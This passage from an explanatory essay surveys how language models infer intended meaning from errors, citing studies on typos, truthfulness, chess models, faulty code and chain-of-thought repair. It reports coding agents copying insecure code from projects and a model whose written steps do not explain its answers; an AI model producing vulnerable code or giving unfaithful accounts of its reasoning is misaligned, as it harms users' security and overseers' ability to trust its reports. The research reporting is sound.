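Finally, probability may separate correct from faulty sentences poorly when they are all pooled together, because some messages are much more common than others. Hu and colleagues tested this in English only, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models never scored above 0.75, even after adjustments for sentence length and word frequency. Within matched pairs, the correct sentence scored higher about 80% of the time.

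These tests are fairly easy to pass. A model that only counted words would also give similar probabilities to two sentences that share nearly all their words. The formula also predicts only that separation may be poor, so good separation would hardly have refuted it. Still, the formula is a good answer to critics who took poor separation as proof that language models have not learned grammar.

The constant error rate is also a simplification, since Qian and Levy found that agreement errors are far more common with some combinations of nouns than with others. The argument still holds, because the probabilities of messages vary far more than error rates do.

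### Guessing who is writing

Errors also carry information about the writer. Suppose that 90% of writers are careful and make an error at 1% of opportunities, while 10% are careless and make one at 20%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9%. A model that predicted 2.9% everywhere would be right on average, but it could predict better by using how often the writer has made errors so far.

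After one error, the probability that the writer is careless is 0.02 / 0.029, or 69%. The predicted error rate at the next opportunity is then 0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.01, or about 14%. The same calculation works for other histories:

| What the writer has done so far | Probability of a careless writer | Predicted error rate at the next opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 2.9% |
| Ten opportunities, no errors | 1.3% | 1.2% |
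| One opportunity, one error | 69% | 14% |
| Two opportunities, two errors | 98% | 20% |

Training rewards this kind of inference. A model that always forecasts a 2.9% chance of error has an average loss of 0.131 per opportunity, while one that could perfectly tell the two types of writer apart would have an average loss of 0.100. So a better predictor will forecast a higher chance of error after seeing one, even though it is no less certain which word is correct. The correct word is still the most likely, at 86% after one error.

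When a model generates text, it uses its own earlier output as evidence of what comes next. An ideal predictor that happened to produce one typo would then assign a higher probability to another, just as it would after seeing a typo by a human writer. Over many documents the error rate would still be 2.9%, but the errors would be concentrated in a few of them.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models working through long tasks made more mistakes when their earlier turns contained mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but it did not happen in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

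That fits the careless-writer calculation, but plain copying could also explain it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that over 75% of seven models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions repeated a mistake already in the conversation. A model that had only inferred that the author was careless should make more mistakes of every kind, rather than mainly repeating one. But a person who has given a wrong answer once may well give it again, so a good predictor of people would repeat it too.

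### Truthful and untruthful authors

The same reasoning applies to sincere mistakes. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models use cues such as a formal style to group authors into types, some more truthful than others. A model that has worked out an author's type can then predict whether that author will state a fact or a myth, even on a topic it has never seen the author write about.

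One study tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on questions from TruthfulQA. A probe given only the model's internal activity while it processed a question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether its answer would be true. Fine-tuning the model on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74% as scored by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% as scored by human raters. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help.

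This rise may partly reflect the design of the test, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of 83 questions about misconceptions, the rise was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues got clearer results from a small artificial experiment. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, the true result of combining 3 and 2 might be 5, and the false result 1. They then trained a small model on equations from several authors, labelled by author. When some authors used the true meaning for nearly every operator and others for almost none, the model extended each author's habits to an operator it had never seen that author use. It did not do this when every author was right about some operators and wrong about others.

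Joshi and colleagues then trained probes to read the true and false answers from the model's activity just before it answered. The probes recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, whether or not the author was truthful. The model seems to have computed both answers and then given the one the author would be expected to give.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models learn to separate truth from falsehood without labels because false statements tend to appear together, so the distinction helps prediction. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The models first memorised the facts and gave the right answer even after a false statement. Much later in training, they began to represent whether the first statement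 was true, and at about the same time became less confident of the right answer after a false one.

Llama 3, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The right answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones. This tended to make the right answer more likely, even after false sentences, which suggests that the direction affects the model's predictions.

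Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. And in the artificial data, the "true" answer is just the most frequent one, so a model that learned truth this way would treat a myth as true if nearly everyone repeated it.

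### Good chess inside a bad player

Chess makes it easier to check whether a model that predicts a mistake also represents the better move, because programs can identify the best move and players have numerical ratings. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a model trained only to predict the next character in game records. A probe on the model's internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained model. The model apparently learned to estimate skill because knowing a player's skill helps predict their moves.

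In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a model's chess knowledge when it predicts a weak player's moves. The model, Maia-2, takes a position and a player's rating and predicts the move a player with that rating would make. They collected over a million positions where it predicts a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for strong ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average at every rating.

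They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move. On new positions, the model found the best move for the lowest-rated players 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. It still reached 80.0% at the lowest rating when the new layer was trained only on activity at the highest. The model's internal activity therefore contained the information needed for the best move even when the model predicted a blunder.

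The researchers retrained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so retraining probably did not simply teach Maia-2 to play better chess. The study is limited because its concepts cover the current board, not plans several moves ahead, and because Maia-2 receives the rating as an input instead of inferring it.

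Language models may also be harder to correct. *Interpretability without actionability*, the medical study that found near-perfect internal signals of hazards, tested four methods of intervening on those signals, and even the best fixed fewer than half of the errors.

### Inference or correlation?

A sceptic might still say that language models learn only which words go together. GPT-2, for example, may rank the moon sentences as it does without representing what anyone meant, because it predicts one word at a time and "moon" is much more common than "moons".

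Output probabilities alone cannot settle the matter because, as with "slat", they give only a total over the possible messages. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) describes this difficulty for sentences like "More students have been to Russia than I have". The study used language models to get the probability of each candidate sentence. It could not get an interpretable estimate from them of how likely a writer was to turn one sentence into another, so it used the number of edits instead.

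The careless-writer calculation is an inference from correlations, so correlation and inference are not really opposites here. A more useful test is whether a model forms an intermediate guess about what the writer meant and then uses it to predict the text that follows. If it does, a probe should find a representation of "salt" after "two cups of slat" but not after "replace the broken slat". Replacing the "salt" representation with one of a wooden slat should make the model predict less about kneading and more about sawing.

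There is good evidence that learning to predict can produce intermediate guesses of this general kind. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small models on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states. The models' activity encoded the probability of each hidden state, including information about symbols beyond the next one.

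Language models also seem to represent whether a sentence is grammatical separately from how likely it is. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary sentences and copies with words randomly added, removed or shuffled. The probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' probabilities did, but was worse at distinguishing plausible from implausible ones, as one would expect if it was detecting grammar.

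Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested more directly whether such probes only detect improbable sentences. They trained probes on improbable correct sentences and probable faulty ones, so that a probe relying on probability would get the answers backwards. Across 25 models, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. But a signal that something is wrong does not identify what the writer meant, and neither study altered the signal to see whether the models use it. Li and Kim also note that nobody yet knows whether grammatical errors cluster in training text, as the careless-writer explanation would require.

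The closest evidence on whether models recover intended words comes from research on how they assemble words from pieces. Software often splits a word into several pieces, called tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models usually rebuild the whole word within a few layers, but never did so for 23% of split words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced the process in twelve models. The network first moves information from the earlier tokens to the last one, then combines it with that token to form the word. This could be a first step towards reading "slat" as "salt", but the 2026 study used correctly spelled words that researchers had artificially split. Joining "sa" and "lt" is easier than recovering "salt" from letters in the wrong order, particularly when those letters spell another word.

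## What do language models do with an error in front of them?

A model should write "slat" if the user wants an exact copy of the blogger's post and "salt" if the user wants a tidied-up one. Models often copy errors that the user would want fixed, or correct ones that the user wants kept. Which mistake they make depends a great deal on the task.

### Misspelled instructions

In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check 500 messages from chatbot users, and over 40% contained typos, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant material. The researchers then planted errors in 1,000 exam questions. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, fell by between 2.5% and 8.2%, depending on the kind of error. Grammatical mistakes did the least harm, perhaps because they are common in training text. Misread letters, like those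 scanning software produces, did more harm than misheard words.

An earlier test of the same model, GPT-3.5, had similar results. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately it judged whether reviews were favourable. Replacing 5% of the characters in Chinese reviews with similar ones lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 85.2% to 84.8%. Missing, extra and wrong words in English reviews lowered it more, from 92.8% to 86.0%.

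Newer models still lose accuracy when questions contain typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typos in 10% of the words in four sets of test questions, either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% on the clean questions, 81.5% with replaced letters and 85.8% with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" made almost no difference to the accuracy of the smaller models in the study.

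GPT-5.4 handled the typos slightly worse when it reasoned at length before answering, at 75.8% with wrong keys and 81.8% with swaps. Each set had only 100 questions, so part of that gap could be chance. But *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, also found that reasoning models were mostly no more robust to noise than others.

Typos cause mistakes partly because they break words into unfamiliar pieces, which makes it harder for the model to assemble the words. The effect also depends on whether the rest of the text contains enough information to recover what was meant. A reader can get from "slat" to "salt" because so few other words fit. But if a swap turns "48 apples" into "84 apples", nothing in the sentence suggests an error. In four smaller models, swaps that changed a number turned a right answer to a maths problem into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared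 with 33% for other swaps.

Some of those "wrong" answers must be correct answers to the altered question. A person given the same problem would also work with 84 apples. So the drop in accuracy on maths problems overstates how badly models cope with typos, although 33% is still a lot for errors most readers would barely notice.

Asking a model to clean up the text before it answers is risky. When Zhu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite the prompt first, its accuracy on reading-comprehension questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote the passages the questions were about. A separate corrector restored the original word about two-thirds of the time, but it also made many incorrect changes and did not reliably improve the answers.

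Robustness also varies between models in ways that their scores on clean text do not predict. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Putting everything in lower case made no difference to any of the 28 better models, probably because the test sentences were already in lower case.

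### Sentences that mean something odd

An instruction with a typo usually has only one reading, but a sentence like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" can be read either literally or as missing a "to" before "the daughter". *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on such sentences, using yes-or-no questions like those people had answered. ChatGPT chose the sensible reading for 92% of the sentences with a missing "to". It averaged 74% across all the implausible sentences, which implies about 56% for those with an extra "to", such as "The mother gave the daughter to the candle".

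The table compares how often people and models choose the sensible reading. The figures for people come from Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013).

| Repair needed | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a missing "to" | 30% to 50% for one-word repairs in general | 92% (ChatGPT, 2022) |
| Ignore a surplus "to" | 30% to 50% for one-word repairs in general | about 56% (ChatGPT, 2022) |
| Turn a passive round ("The girl was kicked by the ball") | 3% | close to 0% (o3-mini and o4-mini) |

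Like people, ChatGPT was more likely to assume that a sentence was missing a word than that it had an extra one, but it made both kinds of repair more often than people did. Whether this was an advantage depends on what the speaker meant, and the sentences in these experiments had no speaker with an intended meaning.

The last row of models comes from Emura and Sugawara (2026), *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They tested seven models on sentences like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and counted only the literal reading as correct. Before the main analysis, they dropped any sentence type on which a model scored below 80%. This removed the "gave the candle the daughter" type for every model, and for the human participants too. Noisy-channel theory predicts that readers repair this type most often, so the low scores may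 well reflect repairs.

Emura and Sugawara also had the models do sums while reading, with the numbers mixed in among the words ("The 2 cocktail + blended 3 = …"). GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini shifted towards sensible readings, though o3-mini and o4-mini still gave the literal reading nearly every time. Fourteen people who did the same task seemed to shift as well. They were less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, by 2.5 points without the sums and 6.4 points with them, but the sample was too small for a statistical test.

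The other four models did about as badly when told to ignore the sums as when told to do them, so the clutter alone was enough to confuse them. Doing the sums had an extra effect only where the right answer was "yes". A model that says "no" more often when confused would produce the same pattern without reinterpreting anything.

Models and people may differ more on sentences that only seem to make sense. People tend to accept sentences like "More students have been to Russia than I have". *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* cites research from 2023 that found no sign of this illusion in the probabilities from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were lower for such sentences than for well-formed ones. But a low probability shows only that the model rates the sentence as unlikely text. The same model might still answer questions about it as if it made sense.

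### Continuing faulty code

Programmers often ask a model to add to code that already has mistakes in it. OpenAI noticed in 2021 that Codex, an early code-writing model, produced worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, changed a single operator in unfinished programs and had models complete them. A 2-billion-parameter model's programs passed less than half as many tests as they did without the change. The task is hard because the model can only add lines at the end, so it has to work around the bug instead of correcting it.

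Bugs that look natural are harder for a model to catch. In an example from *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), GPT-4o had to adapt code containing a "+" that looked right among the neighbouring lines but was wrong for the program as a whole. GPT-4o kept the "+" with 100% probability. When the researchers left the operator blank or replaced it with a "−" that did not fit, GPT-4o produced the correct operator.

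*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 real bugs from Java projects. Each model was given the code that came before the buggy line and had to write the next line. The models produced roughly as many buggy lines as correct ones. According to the paper's summary, 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original bug, but its counts give about 40% overall, with individual models ranging from 15% (Gemma-7B) to 83% (GPT-4o).

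The prompt in this test stops just before the bug, so the model has no error in front of it. A model could reproduce the bug because it remembers the faulty file from training, or because the wrong line is the natural guess at that point, which may be why a programmer wrote it. A second test suggests that memory explains much of GPT-4o's high figure. On more recent bugs, which are less likely to be in its training data, only about 21% of its buggy lines matched the original, though these bugs came from a different set of programs.

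Current models still copy flaws they can see. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which can explore a project's files, edit them and run programs, using models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In one experiment, each agent had to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project where a mistake would let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was safe and one where it was unsafe, for example because it didn't check the size of an input.

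The share of correct and secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a whole new web application next to existing ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share by 3.4 points compared with having none, while secure ones raised it. Telling agents to follow the existing style made the copying worse, and telling them to be careful reduced it but did not stop it.

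The agents seem to have used the existing code as a template, copying its flaws. When Sun and colleagues gave the neighbouring applications flaws that could not arise in the new one, these made little difference to the new code. Flaws of any kind should have made it worse if the agents were only inferring that careless programmers wrote the project. No training is involved, unlike in experiments that fine-tune models on insecure code.

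When the researchers asked the agents to review their own insecure solutions, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 77% of cases. A model's explanation of its own behavior can be unreliable, but the experiment supports this one, because changing only the other code changed what the agents wrote.

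Copying an apparent flaw in code is sometimes reasonable. The programmer may have forgotten a missing size check, or another part of the program may have already checked the input. Programmers also generally want new code to match the old. An agent that silently "corrected" every unusual choice would change some that were intentional, and would be tiresome to work with. But an agent that can recognise a flaw could at least mention it.

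### Carrying on from a wrong step

Language models usually do better on maths problems if they first write out their steps, called a chain of thought. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct chains of thought from three models, changed one number that the answer depended on, and deleted everything after it. Each model then continued from its own altered text. In one example, 60 yogurts make up 16 packs of four instead of 15.

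In some cases the researchers also randomly replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters earlier in the text. These typos don't affect the arithmetic, but they suggest that the text is unreliable. With the typos added, all three models reached the right answer more often. The ranges cover four sets of problems.

| Model | Right answer, no typos | Right answer, with typos |
|---|---|---|
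| GPT-4 | 74% to 79% | 83% to 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% to 70% | 99% to 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% to 73% | 52% to 82% |

The models made more repairs when the surrounding sentences were full of typos, as people did and as noisy-channel theory predicts. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) includes this effect in its formula by making the error model depend on how reliable the speaker is. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes had a smaller effect than the typos, and it didn't clearly help Llama 3.

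Models also recovered more often when the researchers had added 101 to a number than when they had added 1. On one set of problems, Llama 3's recovery rate rose from 32% to 79%. A large error makes the literal reading less believable, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that readers repair small errors more readily than large ones.

For example, suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to the number of packs being 15, 4% to 16 and 0.001% to 116. Suppose also that a writer who means 15 writes 16 in 1% of cases and 116 in 0.1%.

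- If the text says 16, the "error" reading scores 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and the literal reading about 0.04, so the probability of an error is only 19%.
- If the writer is twice as error-prone, the first score doubles and the probability rises to 32%.
- If the text says 116, the scores are 0.00095 and 0.00001, and the probability of an error is 99%.

Repeating an error makes recovery less likely. GPT-4 recovered 95% to 99% of the time when the altered number had appeared correctly earlier, but only 26% to 54% of the time when the researchers put the wrong number in twice. The theory also predicts this, because two slips that produce the same wrong number are much less likely than one.

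The theory does not predict whether the model will mention the repair. GPT-4 usually corrected the number openly or redid the sum. Claude 3 Opus almost never did. After the typos, it typically continued as if nothing were wrong and still reached the right answer, so its written steps do not explain the answer. It may have repaired the number internally, or it may have ignored the damaged text and solved the problem again from the question, since these problems were easy enough to allow that.

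These results also seem to conflict with the evidence that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Both responses to a careless writer are reasonable, because predicting what the writer will do next means expecting more errors, while getting the right answer means double-checking what is already there. All three models in this experiment were chat models, which developers train to give good answers as well as to predict text, and that may be why they did more checking. They date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

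### Copying exactly

A preference for likely words helps with typos but hurts when the task is to reproduce something unlikely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of autoregression* (2024) with a simple cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, so how likely that solution is in English should not matter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

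GPT-4's errors often made the message more ordinary. In one coded sentence, names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed for security reasons". When the researchers altered one word of a probable sentence to make it improbable but still grammatical, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the more probable version more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with the same formula that turns "slat" into "salt". A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior would make no difference. If a model is slightly unsure of the letters, the prior can affect its answer. Suppose the code fits "chanted" ten times as well as "changed", but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The wrong word, "changed", then comes out five times as likely as the right one. GPT-4 also did far worse with shifts that people rarely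 use, scoring under 3% on most of them. The study didn't ask for step-by-step working, which would have improved the scores, and all its models are now old.

Over-correction also appears when the task is to fix only what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite correct parts of a text into more common phrasing, especially in longer sentences. The problem lessened when they gave it a few examples of the corrections they wanted. On Chinese texts with mixed errors, the share of unacceptable results fell from 12% to 7%.

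The same thing happens with models that transcribe documents from images. Historians generally want a transcript to keep the original spelling, including mistakes. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examined how vision-language models, which take both images and text, transcribe historical documents from Uruguay. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" to "abejas" (bees) but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of "permanentes". A historian studying spelling could not use such a transcript, because a correct spelling might be the writer's or the model's. DocTR, a program built only to read text from images, misread some letters but did not seem to correct spelling.

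*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen et al., 2026) attributes the difference to training. Training penalizes dedicated text-reading models for every wrong character, which keeps their output close to the image. Vision-language models learn to generate plausible text, so their output can differ slightly from the image as long as the meaning still fits.

A text with fewer errors can therefore be more misleading. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), researchers trained a model to transcribe medieval English court rolls and then had Google's Gemini correct its output. In one difficult case of 161 words, the first model made 24 errors and the corrected version had 10. The medievalists on the team nevertheless warned that Gemini's version could mislead where the rougher one would not. An incomprehensible word at least prompts a reader to check the original roll.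 They considered a wrong word that fits the context more serious than an incomprehensible one, and a simple misspelling the least serious.

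## When does a model trained on imperfect people do better than all of them?

Favouring likely words can spoil a transcript, but it can also make a model better than the people it learned from. Simon, the deaf boy, outdid his parents by favouring the forms they used most often. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can do the same and tests the idea on chess.

Zhang and colleagues say a model transcends its demonstrators when its average score on a test is higher than the best single demonstrator's. The model can still do worse than a demonstrator on some questions. The demonstrators don't have to be good, and some of the people Zhang and colleagues call experts were near-beginners.

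### Why copying the average is not enough

In their set-up, every expert meets the same range of situations, and each training example records the response of one expert picked at random. The model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, so it learns the average of the experts' probabilities, which gives the lowest loss.

Drawing a response from this average at a temperature of 1 amounts to picking an expert at random and doing what that expert would do. The model's expected score, R, is therefore the average of the k experts' scores:

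R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

A model that performs at the average of the players it imitates can't do better than the best of them. If three players find the best move 30%, 35% and 40% of the time, the model will find it 35% of the time. It can equal the best player only if all the players are equally good.

At low temperatures the model no longer reproduces the average, so the proof does not apply. Near zero, the model always gives the response with the highest average probability, which is like holding a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other option. They prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if the vote does. Their temperature formula differs slightly from the p^(1/T) given earlier, but the two agree near zero.

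Suppose a chess position has seven legal moves, and players choose the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates them will also play the best move 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it will play that move about 73% of the time, and near zero almost every time. The same percentages would describe one person who moves at random 70% of the time and otherwise plays the best move. Zhang and colleagues show that a single noisy expert like this is enough, since a lower temperature favors the most common choice, whether the choices come from many people or from one person on different occasions.

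Voting can even cancel mistakes that each person makes regularly, provided different people make different ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each play the best move in a position 40% of the time and a blunder 60% of the time, but their blunders are different moves. In their combined games, the best move gets 40% of the votes and each blunder gets 30%, so the best move wins.

A vote among specialists can also do better than any one of them. Suppose each of ten players knows the best move in a different tenth of positions and otherwise guesses at random among seven moves. In every position, the best move gets about 23% of the votes and each other move gets about 13%, so the vote always finds the best move, while each player alone finds it about 23% of the time.

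All of these cases depend on the best move being the most common one. Suppose instead that 45% of players make the same tempting blunder, 35% find the best move, and 10% choose each of two other moves.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered errors | Chance of the best move, one tempting blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 27% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

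At a temperature of 0.5, the tempting blunder seems to do no harm, because the best move gains about as much probability from the two rare moves as it loses to the blunder. Near zero, the model blunders every time and does worse than the people it learned from.

A real game contains both kinds of position. If 60% of positions held such a trap and the rest had scattered errors, the vote would pick the best move 40% of the time and the players 37%. A model can therefore do better than its demonstrators overall even though it always repeats the mistakes they share. But counting best moves may overstate how well the model plays, since one blunder can lose more than several good moves gain.

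### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them, counting a draw as half a win. Each model had 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and learned to predict the next character of a game record, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". None received the rules, the players' ratings or the board position.

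To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player in their training data. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The 1500 model did not surpass the players in its training data at any temperature.

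The researchers then took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at near-zero temperature and compared its moves with ones it might have sampled at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, so a model can gain a lot by avoiding a few blunders.

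Even so, the vote missed Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time. Many of those misses were probably harmless, since several moves can be nearly as good, and the model's move was among Stockfish's top five 67% of the time. But the weak players' most common move was clearly not always the best.

Earlier models of human chess show a similar pattern over a wider range of players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced nine models, called Maia, that predict the move a person would play. Each learned from games by players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating at the time was about 1525.

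Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the rating band of the players it was trained on. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The weakest Maia does seem to play above its band, but the strongest does not seem to. Their Lichess pages showed ratings of 1459 for Maia 1100 and 1686 for Maia 1900 in blitz, a fast form of chess. The two models were 227 points apart, compared with 800 for the two groups of players.

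On tactical puzzles, the gap between the Maia models almost disappeared. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a post by a Lichess blogger, describes a test on 20,552 puzzles in which the models for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at ratings of 1336, 1362 and 1363. In the blogger's earlier trials, the models had mostly got the same positions right and the same ones wrong.

A committee also keeps the mistakes its members share. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a pawn move to b6 that is tempting but wrong. Only the Maias for ratings below about 1500 predict it. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. It couldn't do so this often if such blunders were purely random.

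### Why did the 1500 model fall short?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors become less varied as players improve. On this view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. As evidence, they report that players' moves in roughly 3,000 common positions from each set of games varied less as the rating cap rose.

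This is weak support because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. It also measures the variety of moves rather than of errors. Better players may vary less because more of them find the best move, which would help the vote. A more direct test would check how often the most common move is the best one under each cap.

The 1500 model may have failed only because models of this design can't play much above 1500. All three had the same design, and the two that succeeded had lower ratings to beat and both ended up near 1500. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* used a model of the same size, trained on games with an average rating of 1690, and describes that average as above the model's ability.

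However, model size alone does not set the ceiling at 1500. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) tested a larger model against both of these 50-million-parameter models, with every program always playing the legal move it rated most likely. The model trained on unrestricted games trailed the larger model by 166 rating points, and the 1500 model trailed it by 363. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) used the same small models as starting points for imitating grandmasters. Starting from a model with a higher rating cap helped only a little, while starting from the model with no cap helped a lot. This may be because the uncapped model learned from stronger games, or because it trained for longer. The settings in the two original papers imply that it processed about five times as much text.

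Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*: stronger players plan further ahead. They, too, found that the weakest Maias seem to beat the players they imitate, while Maia 1900 falls hundreds of rating points short of its players. But Maia 1900 did not clearly fall short in games so fast that players have little time to plan.

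To test the idea, Jacob and colleagues let the Maias examine possible continuations before choosing a move, while favouring moves that people would be likely to play. At the best setting, this raised the accuracy of predicting players' moves from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated 1900. The larger gain for the 1900-rated players suggests that strong players plan ahead. Looking ahead also made the models much stronger.

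*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that all the systems it tested without search did progressively worse against stronger players. Adding a search that adapts to the position reduced its model's average error in matching opponents' strength from 127 rating points to 49.

Imitating the best players does not close the gap either. Badanin fine-tuned 14 copies of a model, each on the games of one elite player, such as Garry Kasparov or Bobby Fischer. Thirteen copies became better at predicting their player's moves, but all 14 stayed within about 40 points of the original model's rating of 1890 on Stockfish's own scale. Players this strong make few errors for a vote to remove, and the model probably lacks their ability to calculate.

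The explanations may overlap, since players who do not look far enough ahead tend to fall into the same traps. But none of these studies added search to the 1500 model or trained it for longer, so the cause of its failure is still unclear.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This shows that a model's most likely answer is better than its average one, but it doesn't show that the model outperforms the people who wrote its training text.

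### Voting, choosing and combining

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can do better than everyone it imitates. It can take a vote, draw on whoever knows the subject, or combine facts known to different people. The researchers tested all three in an invented world with about 25,000 people, places and things and 54,500 facts about them, so no model could have seen them before. Simulated experts with different beliefs wrote sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

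**Voting** requires independent errors. In this experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. After training on 100 such experts, a small model that always gave its most likely answer got over 80% of the facts right. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

The vote works because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 scatter their answers. With only five experts, about a third of the facts would be unknown to all of them. For many of the other facts, the correct answer would get one vote, and so would each of four different wrong answers.

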